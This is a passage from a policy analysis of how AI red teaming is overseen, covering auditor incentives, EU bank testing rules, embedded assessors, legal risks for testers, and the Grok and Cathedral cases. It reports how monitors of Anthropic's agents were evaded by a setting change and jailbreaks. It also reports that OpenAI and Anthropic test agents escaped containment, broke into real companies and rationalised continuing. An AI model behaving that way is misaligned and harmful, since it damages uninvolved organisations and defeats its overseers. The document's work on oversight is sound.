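A red team's work is much harder to recheck than a measurement of the dust in a chimney, where two teams should get similar numbers and the law sets a limit to compare them with. Two red teams that attack the same chatbot may find quite different flaws because one is more skilled or luckier, and there is no agreed unit for adding the flaws up. If a regulator paid testers by how closely they matched a second team, as Gujarat did, it would penalise a team that found a flaw nobody else had thought of. Finding such flaws is the main reason to have a red team. Paying per flaw wouldn't work well either, because testers would look for easy ones.

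A regulator could still recheck parts of the work. A second team could rerun the recorded attacks to see whether they behave as reported, and check that the first team spent the time it claimed. The regulator could also plant a flaw in a copy of the model and see whether the testers report it. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work in favour of contracts in which the client secretly tests the monitor this way. A planted flaw would expose testers who were lazy or covering for the company, but it wouldn't show whether diligent testers had missed a flaw that the regulator didn't know about either.

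Who pays the testers probably matters more because there is no agreed measure, and a biased judgement is harder to detect than a false measurement. Credit ratings are also judgements. Duflo and colleagues mention a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the one paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

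Random assignment also needs enough testers to choose from. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, but only a few organisations can assess a frontier model. Each also needs time to learn how a company's systems work. For markets like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year. To prevent companies from dropping evaluators for finding too many problems, an AI regulator could keep a short list of approved evaluators, assign one to each developer for three years, and pay them from a levy on all developers.

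Independent testers would have less effect where nobody acts on their reports. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off power or water to about a tenth of the plants, so managers had good reason to care what an honest auditor would report. Under California's law, a bad red-team result has no automatic consequence. Better testers would give the public more reliable information but might not change what the developer does.

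### How European regulators direct attacks on banks

The European Union requires some banks to let a red team attack them. Each bank picks and pays the testers, but a public authority has to approve most decisions the bank could use to weaken the test.

The method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework for "threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming" that the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018. Authorities and banks could choose whether to use it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for selected financial institutions. The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025).

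The authority decides which institutions have to be tested. It starts from a list that includes banks important enough to endanger the financial system, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, major trading venues and the largest insurers. It can excuse an institution on the list if a test isn't justified, or add one that isn't on it. Tests take place at least every three years unless the authority changes the interval. The ECB is the authority for the euro area's most significant banks.

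A test takes the better part of a year, and only a few people at the bank know about it, because defenders who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. It goes roughly like this:

1. The bank proposes which critical functions the testers will attack, and the authority approves the scope.
2. An outside intelligence firm works out who might really attack this bank and how. The bank chooses at least three scenarios, with advice from the authority, which also has to approve the firm's report.
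3. The testers write a plan, which the bank and the authority both approve.
4. The testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks and report to both every week. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the next line of defence.
5. Attackers and defenders replay the attack together. The bank then sends the authority a plan for repairs.

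An outside team normally needs a manager with five years' experience, at least two other testers with two years each, and references from five earlier assignments. The bank can't sign a contract if the authority thinks the testers don't qualify. The significant banks that the ECB supervises directly must use outside testers every time. Other institutions can use their own staff if the authority agrees and the staff have worked there for at least a year, but they must use an outside team for every third test. A team of employees and outsiders counts as internal, so adding one consultant doesn't meet this requirement.

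The authority sees the plan, the weekly updates and the testers' report, but it can ask the bank to leave out sensitive details. The summary for senior managers and authorities should omit technical findings about weaknesses, according to the ECB's *Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025). This is sensible, because attackers would want to steal a central file of ways to break into Europe's banks.

The authority needs to know what the bank will do next, so for every finding the repair plan has to give the cause, the remedy, the expected completion date, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. AISI had no right to demand such a plan from OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra.

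The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) states that the test "will not result in a 'pass or fail'", because its purpose is to show the bank its strengths and weaknesses. A pass mark would also be hard to set, since a skilled team with 12 weeks and occasional help will often get in somewhere, and a break-in alone doesn't show that the bank was careless. A bank that could fail would also have more reason to look for weak testers and propose a narrow scope.

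A bank can still face consequences for testing badly. At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the test met the requirements. If it didn't, the ECB can withhold the attestation or make the bank start again, according to its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). The Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let the officials who manage a test supervise the same bank while the test is running. The supervisors learn about the findings afterwards, so a bank couldn't expect them to overlook a serious weakness it had ignored.

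It is less certain how well this works than it was in Gujarat. The detailed rules came into force only in July 2025, and there is no comparison between these banks and similar ones that hired red teams without an authority watching. The testers may also still be thinking about their next contract, but they would find it hard to go easy on the bank while sending weekly reports to an official who has read the plan.

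Much of this could work for AI. A regulator could approve the scope and the testers, require a repair plan and attest that the test was serious, without deciding how safe a model has to be. The minimum length would be a big change, because Europe's Code of Practice for AI treats 20 business days as enough for most model evaluations, and Apollo Research had three days with Astra.

Covert tests would also be useful because they would show whether the company's monitoring staff notice an attack, although the model might still detect the test. The main difficulty is that finding out whether a chatbot treats people fairly is a much less well-defined job than that of bank testers, who try to reach agreed targets in particular computer systems. Approving the scope of a test would therefore give an AI regulator more influence over which harms count.

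### Auditors for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors who would examine a company as a whole, including its security, its internal use of AI and how its managers make decisions about safety. The audits would cover a much wider range of harms than the catastrophic risks California regulates. That range includes addiction to AI and self-harm, so GPT-4o's flattery would fall within it.

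They want every frontier developer to start at the lowest of their four assurance levels. The leading companies should soon move to the second, at which auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look beyond single models. The levels help a reader judge how far to trust an audit, but they don't determine who hires the auditor, and even an auditor with full access could still want the company to hire it again.

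Brundage and colleagues therefore add separate safeguards for independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company they audit and work under standard terms, so that companies couldn't shop around for favourable ones. Auditors would also choose their own measures and criteria. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. People would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction.

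They also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that would follow government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. Duflo and colleagues note that when Congress created that board, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

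Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but none of their eight recommended next steps would change who pays. The Gujarat trial suggests this is a serious omission. Under the old system there, auditors were accredited, could serve a plant only for a limited time, and could be struck off, but they still invented readings, partly because nobody rechecked them. A body that audits the auditors would probably have to repeat a random share of audits itself, or at least the parts a second team can repeat.

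Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI companies, and they might gain work from its proposals. They also know better than most people what AI companies currently keep from outsiders.

### Assessors inside the company

Charnock and colleagues want to put outside assessors in the developer's offices, with access to systems, documents and staff comparable to that of employees who do similar work. They call this an embedded assessment. Inspectors already work on site at nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses.

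In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting could disguise an agent's activity and make the monitors much less likely to check it. The system also missed helper agents started by other agents, and simple jailbreaks worked against the monitors even when they had been given a warning about the attack. An outsider who could only send prompts to a finished model could hardly have discovered any of this.

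That summer, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, visited OpenAI to investigate how its agents had broken into another company's systems. They planned to stay two days but stayed six. They still couldn't question the model involved, and roughly a tenth of the agents' activity was missing from the records. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to host embedded assessors, and Anthropic's has promised a continuing arrangement.

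Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors stay in place continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The company could redact sensitive information but not a finding just because it looks bad, and the assessors would disclose whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request for information. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, if that failed, to a government body.

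Companies have several objections to letting outsiders in.

Assessors may learn a company's secrets, for example by overhearing a conversation about an unreleased product or seeing how engineers solve a hard problem. Charnock and colleagues reply that the company can supervise assessors, issue their laptops, keep them away from unrelated work and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. They add that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because the company doesn't have to send passwords or confidential files to someone else's network. Their reply is strong, particularly since employees with the same knowledge may be free to leave for a competitor.

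Assessments can expose a company to embarrassment and lawsuits. An assessor might discover that a safeguard the company has praised in public doesn't work, and a court could order the assessor to hand over the evidence. Charnock and colleagues largely accept this risk as unavoidable, since an assessment that could never reveal anything bad would be pointless. They also concede that while assessments are voluntary, a company that gives assessors access takes on legal risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. This is a good argument for requiring every large developer to take part.

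One of their possible remedies, a contract clause that lets a company withdraw before the assessors publish, would be harmful. The company could suppress the report that the public most needed to see, and the assessors would know this while writing it. If a company insists on the clause, it should at least have to announce the assessment beforehand, so that outsiders notice when no report appears.

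Assessments take up the time of engineers, lawyers and managers, and reviewing agents' records is expensive. At OpenAI, the AI-assisted analysis alone used about $400,000 in computing credits. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard contracts and having a member of staff coordinate each visit, and they expect the value of finding serious weaknesses to far exceed the cost. This seems right for the largest developers, since the break-in that METR and Redwood were investigating had delayed OpenAI's research at great expense, but the cost would be much harder for a small company to bear.

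Expertise is scarce, and Charnock and colleagues admit that evaluators may have to take people away from testing models before release. They expect demand to produce more evaluators over time, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations pool their specialists in the meantime. Neither answer helps much in the next year or two. Scarcity gives evaluators some bargaining power, because a developer that dislikes one can't easily find another. But evaluators also have few potential clients, so losing access to Anthropic or OpenAI would harm them seriously.

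**Capture.** An assessor who works alongside a company's engineers every day may start to see problems as they do, or hope for a job at the company. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest this is too pessimistic, since better incentives led the same audit firms to report more truthfully. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the trial can't show whether someone who works at a company for months would stay independent.

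A ban on joining competitors protects the company's secrets but does nothing about capture. The rule for certain senior American bank examiners is more useful here, because it bars them for a year afterwards from taking paid work from a bank they examined. Brundage and colleagues' waiting periods for auditors would serve the same purpose. Rotating the assessors would also help, although each new one would have to learn the company's systems. It would cost less to send in a second organisation unannounced for a week each year, with access to the first one's notes. The second organisation would repeat some of the tests and look for anything the first had stopped noticing.

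## Does the law protect or deter people who test AI systems?

Assessors who work inside a company have a contract that lets them attack its systems, but most people who test AI don't. To find out whether a city's SNAP chatbot leaks applicants' addresses, a researcher may have to open an ordinary account and try to make the chatbot leak one, as a thief would. The law can protect researchers who do this in good faith or treat them like thieves.

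### What uninvited testers risk

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to get into a computer without authorisation or to take information from parts of it that are off limits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a system don't commit this crime just by using it for a forbidden purpose. A researcher who asks a chatbot trick questions is therefore probably safe, but one who gets it to reveal a stranger's file is at greater risk, because a prosecutor could argue that the file was off limits.

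Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Before that, fear of prosecution had discouraged researchers from reporting flaws, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). The policy is about security research, so it may not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot discriminates or gives false legal advice. It also doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

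Copyright law is a smaller worry. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in 2024 researchers asked for one for testing AI for bias and other harmful output. The Office recommended against it, largely because it thought account bans and terms of service were the real obstacles. This suggests that most red teaming doesn't violate the Act, but a court could disagree.

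Terms of service often forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, which red teams set out to do. A company that objects is more likely to close the account than to sue, and losing an account halfway through a study can end it. Midjourney, for instance, suspended the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would reproduce scenes from films.

It is hard to tell how much research these rules prevent. Lawsuits against good-faith AI red teamers seem very rare, so the risk of ending up in court may be small. But a study that a university's lawyers stop in advance leaves no public record.

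### Promises not to sue or ban

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for researchers who test AI companies' models in good faith and follow the companies' rules for disclosing flaws. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers (the legal part) or suspend their accounts (the technical part). More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

The technical promise, not to suspend researchers' accounts, is harder to keep because a company sees only a user trying to extract something dangerous, and anyone it catches can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, so that companies wouldn't choose their own critics. They also proposed that companies explain suspensions and let researchers appeal.

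Several companies already promised to protect people who looked for security holes, but mostly not people who researched other harms. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, which would give a tester who had embarrassed either company good reason to worry.

Companies and governments have since adopted parts of the idea. The companies that signed Europe's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against the independent evaluators they admit after a model's release by taking legal action or blocking their accounts. In return, the evaluators mustn't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or use their findings as a threat, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its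 clients can adopt. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to protect good-faith security researchers who meet certain conditions. Of these protections, only the Portuguese law applies without a company's consent, but it covers security flaws and not, for example, discrimination.

Companies also run their own access programmes. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded one that lets vetted security professionals test its strongest models with fewer safeguards than ordinary accounts have, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). But Anthropic decides who gets in, and the 2024 proposal warned that such programmes can't replace independent research because the company chooses the participants.

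### Where to send a flaw

Testers who are safe from lawsuits still have to find someone who will fix a flaw they find. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, from AI companies, security agencies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know that the companies' reporting channels existed. Those who did often couldn't tell which one to use. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately, on forms with 7 to 53 fields. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports to competitors whose models may have the same weakness. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which matters to a tester who broke the terms of service to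 find the flaw.

FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, lets a tester fill in one form and send it to many recipients. The tester first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, although developers wanted more detail. They can't easily reproduce a flaw without knowing which version of a model the tester used and how. The system doesn't keep the reports, because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

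Security researchers tried early versions of the reporting form on flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to clearer wording. Nobody has yet measured whether the reporting system gets more flaws reported or fixed. Several AI companies helped design it, which should make them more willing to use it, but a company can still ignore even a fully completed form.

The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. In late November 2026 the firm told Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, that the five flaws it had made public had fixes, but many of those it had reported privately were still waiting for them. Publicity may have hurried the repairs, or the firm may have waited for fixes before making the flaws public, as security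 researchers often do.

If a FLARE-AI user says a flaw involves child abuse material, the form doesn't accept the report and directs the user to the proper authorities. Sending the evidence could itself be a crime.

### When a successful test is a crime

Testing whether an image model will produce sexual images of children can be a crime, because a successful test creates one. In the UK, creating such an image is illegal even if it is entirely artificial, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). In the United States, images not based on a real child have some constitutional protection unless they are obscene. But sexually explicit images of children nearly always would be obscene, according to Lawfare, so an American tester could hardly rely on that protection.

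The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them removed, says it identified more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Developers therefore have good reason to check their models, and some try to do so without making anything illegal. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, suggests treating a model as capable of producing abuse images if it can depict both children and adult nudity. A developer might then remove one of the two from the training data. But Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results in which her team had filtered out about 94 per cent of the images of a concept such as children, and the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. If those results hold, developers can't assume that filtering has worked.

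An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that its engineers, whose job is to protect children, would do more red teaming if they knew which parts of it were legal. This is unusually direct evidence that the law deters testing.

### The Grok scandal

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Most of the people were women, but some were children. On 28 December, Grok posted an image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16 years old, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*. Grok's account later posted an apology, but only because a user had prompted the chatbot to write one.

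Authorities in many countries acted within weeks, using laws that they already had:

- Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok under their rules on online content.
- Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act.
- The European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms.
- Ireland's data protection regulator opened one under European privacy law.
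- California's attorney general investigated xAI and ordered it to stop producing the images.

Musk's companies restricted the image tool under this pressure. British and European regulators are also investigating whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal images. A company can therefore face regulatory action for failing to assess a danger it can't fully test without breaking the law.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, argued in a *New York Times* article in January 2026 that current law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from criminals, and that this scares companies away from rigorous testing. She called on Congress to create a safe harbour. She compared the situation with computer security, where, according to Newser's summary of her argument, the Justice Department protected researchers only after major Russian hacks.

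Pfefferkorn had been arguing for legal protection for testers since before the scandal, and had told Mithani about several ways to provide it. A narrowly drawn federal statute would be the most secure. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute, or the president could issue an order, but a later administration could cancel either. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but that wouldn't work for a large number of companies.

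A safe harbour could also protect people who pose as testers to obtain abuse images. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This would make the rule harder to misuse, but it would also exclude the independent researchers who most need protection from companies.

Pixel Envy's blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn about the law but doubts that xAI has much interest in a safer model, because the company has marketed Grok as unfiltered. The scandal supports this doubt, since many of the images showed adults, and xAI could have legally tested for those with photographs of consenting volunteers. Fear of prosecution may explain why a careful company tests too little for child abuse images, but it can't explain most of Grok's failures.

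### Britain's authorised testers

Britain has gone further than the United States, but its testers still seem to be waiting for protection. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets ministers make regulations that create a legal defence for people they authorise to test whether technology can produce illegal sexual material. The defence can cover extreme pornography and intimate images of adults as well as images of children. As of early December, ministers don't appear to have made any regulations. Until they do, a tester who creates an abuse image has no protection under this section.

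The government plans to authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test AI systems, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Ministers could attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission, and testers who break the conditions could face a fine. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the details belong in regulations because the technology changes quickly. Parliament must approve the regulations, but not each authorisation. The government also plans to set up an expert group to guard against leaks and look after testers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

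Authorising testers is a sensible way to deal with impostors, because officials can check who the testers are before they start. Authorising charities also avoids leaving all the testing to the developers. But an academic who criticises the government or a large company will need a minister's permission to test, so much depends on how ministers choose whom to authorise.

The defence also doesn't require anyone to test. In a parliamentary debate in March 2026, reported in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*, one speaker called it "permission, not obligation". A careful developer would benefit from the defence as it stands, but one that preferred not to know about the risk could still choose not to test. The speaker wanted to make companies assess the risk and reduce it within 14 days. The defence would complement such a duty, since it would be unfair to require a test that could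 send the tester to prison.

American testers are less likely to gain legal protection soon. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on abuse images, but the exemption doesn't protect testers from federal prosecution. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks other states for a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work, which wouldn't prevent federal prosecution either. A 2025 Senate bill would protect companies that screen their training data for abuse images, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. The Senate has also passed a bill to protect firms that store such images for the police. Neither activity is red teaming, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed any protection for testers. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Washington see a safe harbour as a favour to big technology companies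 that they think deserve punishment.

### Test reports as evidence

Companies that test their own products face a different legal risk, because people harmed by a product could use the test results against the company in court. Suppose a red team warns the supplier of the SNAP chatbot that the bot invents deadlines, but the supplier launches it anyway and a family loses its benefits. The family's lawyer would want to use the red team's report as evidence.

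In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke advise companies on how to keep red-teaming reports out of court. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications whose main purpose is legal advice. A company can't protect routine testing just by copying in a lawyer. But it can run two separate exercises, one to improve the product and one in which outside lawyers direct the testers and look for legal risks. This approach is modeled on a case about a data breach at the retailer Target, which ran two parallel investigations and kept the lawyers' investigation private. Eichen and colleagues thought privilege would probably apply to AI red teaming, though no court had ruled on the question when they wrote.

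The advice can harm others by limiting who learns about a system's faults. A company that shows part of a privileged report to a regulator may lose protection for the rest, so Eichen and colleagues consider it safest to disclose nothing, or as little as possible. They also recommend showing the findings to as few employees as possible, which means an engineer on another product with the same fault might never hear about it.

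Privilege protects the report but not the facts in it. The family's lawyer could still question the supplier's staff under oath about what they knew. But the lawyer would have to know what to ask, and a journalist or a regulator without legal powers couldn't question the staff under oath.

EU law gives companies less room to conceal what their testing finds. CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* warns that flaws a developer knew about from testing could help make its product legally "defective" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A developer can't always avoid this risk by not testing or not keeping records, because the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to test them and document the tests. The directive also allows a court to order a company to disclose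 evidence and to presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

American law could reduce the conflict between privilege and disclosure without abolishing privilege. Banks can already give documents to their federal supervisors without losing the right to withhold them from others. A similar rule for AI would let regulators read and act on red-team reports that companies now have a reason to hide, though the public still wouldn't see them.

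### Defences for companies that find their own violations

Some legislators have tried to reward testing instead. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company cannot be found liable if it discovers its violation through testing, including red teaming. The original 2024 version of Colorado's AI Act offered a defence with more conditions. The company had to discover and cure the violation as a result of red teaming, user feedback or internal review, and it also had to follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as NIST's. Colorado postponed the Act before it took effect, so the 2024 wording is useful mainly as a model, not as a guide to current law.

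Colorado's 2024 text requires a company to "cure" a violation before it can use the defence. Suppose a company's red team finds in March that its hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants, and the company keeps selling it until December. Under that text, the company would have no defence until it fixed the software. The Texas defence has no explicit repair requirement. The state's attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation before suing, but a company that meets this deadline doesn't need the defence. Read literally, the Texas defence therefore seems to help mainly companies that found a violation and didn't fix it in time, though a court might well reject that reading.

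The Texas defence may not come up often, because most of the law's prohibitions apply only to people who build or use AI with harmful intent. A red team can show that hiring software rejects older applicants, but not that its makers wanted it to.

A well-designed defence could still be worthwhile. Without one, a company that looks for violations collects evidence against itself, while a competitor that never looks can plead ignorance. A defence removes some of the competitor's advantage. It also discourages secrecy, because a company that wants credit for its tests has to show them to the court. Eichen and colleagues note that courts don't let companies use privilege as both "a sword and a shield".

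Such a defence should have at least Colorado's condition. Even a prompt cure doesn't help applicants the software has already rejected. Both states' defences apply only when the attorney general enforces the AI law, so a rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law. But applicants can't sue over a violation they never hear about. Legislators could make the defence depend on telling the people affected, which would reward diligence without leaving those people to bear the harm.

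### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 a dispute began over how far testers may go when a company invites them to attack its systems. Anthropic, like many technology companies, runs a bug bounty, a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws under published rules. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to the US government and businesses, tested Anthropic through this programme using AI agents. In under 12 hours the agents reached internal systems through a flaw in another company's business software, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral's researchers saw salary details, meeting notes and staff messages about advanced models.

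Anthropic confirmed that they had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, and that the data included some business contacts and basic account details. They hadn't reached customers' conversations with Anthropic's models, its AI code or the models' parameters. Anthropic stressed that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. This is consistent with the 12 hours, which may cover only the successful attempt.

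Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about whether Cathedral kept to the rules. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty's terms, not truthfully disclosing everything it had done in the systems, and exaggerating what the findings meant for national security. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, as good practice requires.

Cathedral and Anthropic each have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, so an alarming report helps it attract customers. Anthropic would rather the public heard about a tester who broke the rules than about its own weak defences. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, read the report at the *Washington Post*'s request and concluded that the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.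 His conclusion does not settle whether the tester broke the rules while finding the problem.

One difficulty is that Anthropic can authorise attacks on its own systems but not on its suppliers' software. Real attackers don't respect that boundary, so a test that does will miss some of the most likely ways in. A bounty could deal with this by listing the suppliers that have agreed to take part. It could also require testers to stop and report as soon as they have proved they can get in, before they open any files. Cathedral's researchers evidently saw some of what was inside, but how much they needed to see to prove their point is debatable.

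Someone other than the two companies should settle such arguments. If Anthropic alone decides whether a tester acted in good faith, future testers may stop early or stay away, and if testers decide for themselves, the limits will do little to restrain them. A neutral organisation could keep a complete log of what the tester did and compare it with the rules. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which already helps companies deal with flaws in shared software, is a plausible choice.

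## Which rules apply when a test itself causes harm?

Cathedral had an invitation to attack Anthropic, but in 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part. Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these break-ins.

### Tests that reached real companies

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack when they ran without many of the safeguards it applies to its products. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they left it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI believes they were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may have no solution.

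The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet, neither of which it was allowed to do |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents cause an outage, then resumes testing within days |
| 11 July | Agents start running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
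| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents obtained some private data and a way into Hugging Face's internal messaging, and they copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) later added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's customers lost no data, but the company took nine days to learn that its models were inside another company's servers. It has since concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

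The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, three Anthropic models got into the systems of three organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

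| Model | What it did outside the test | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious code that 15 outside systems ran, and got into a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| An unnamed research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped |
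| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Not yet studied in depth |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. It later withdrew part of that explanation. Its follow-up assessment reports replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. This could matter in law, because a badly configured test is a failure of containment, whereas a developer has to assess the risk that a model is willing to attack strangers before selling it.

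A congressional letter to Anthropic, released by Rep. Casar's office, complains that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. The January incident took about seven months to find.

Other testers have had similar accidents. Google announced in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Mythos 5 was also on the live internet when it exceeded its permitted scope in AISI's hacking exercise, but in that case the testers had given it access on purpose (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A rule that covered only developers would therefore not cover some of the organisations that run dangerous tests, such as AISI.

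### Does the AI Act cover a test?

The AI Act mostly regulates products. It applies to a general-purpose model when a company places the model on the EU market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory. OpenAI never planned to test its agents on Hugging Face, so the phrase fits the incident poorly.

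Article 2(6) also exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. OpenAI says the model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. The company could try to use both exemptions, but "solely" would be hard to prove if the prototype was also helping it develop products.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Act also covers AI systems that a company "puts into service", but Scannell considers it a stretch to describe an escaped agent that way. The legal definition, quoted in Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), supports him because it requires a system's first use to be for "its intended purpose", and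 OpenAI didn't intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

The opposing argument starts from the duty to manage systemic risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission lists loss of control and cyberattacks among such risks. These incidents involved both. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties last from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired.

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, distinguishes two questions: whether the Act covers a model that a company keeps for its own use, and what a company must do before release if the Act does cover its model. The second is easier to answer because the Code of Practice requires companies to manage risks during development as well as after release.

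Anthropic later offered Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 to customers. If it offered them in the EU, its duty to assess their risks would probably also cover the earlier testing. OpenAI's prototype never went on sale, so the same duty may never have applied to it. That would be strange, since the prototype seems to have done the most damage. Even Pistillo, who argues for covering models in internal use, concludes that testing before such use arguably falls outside the Act.

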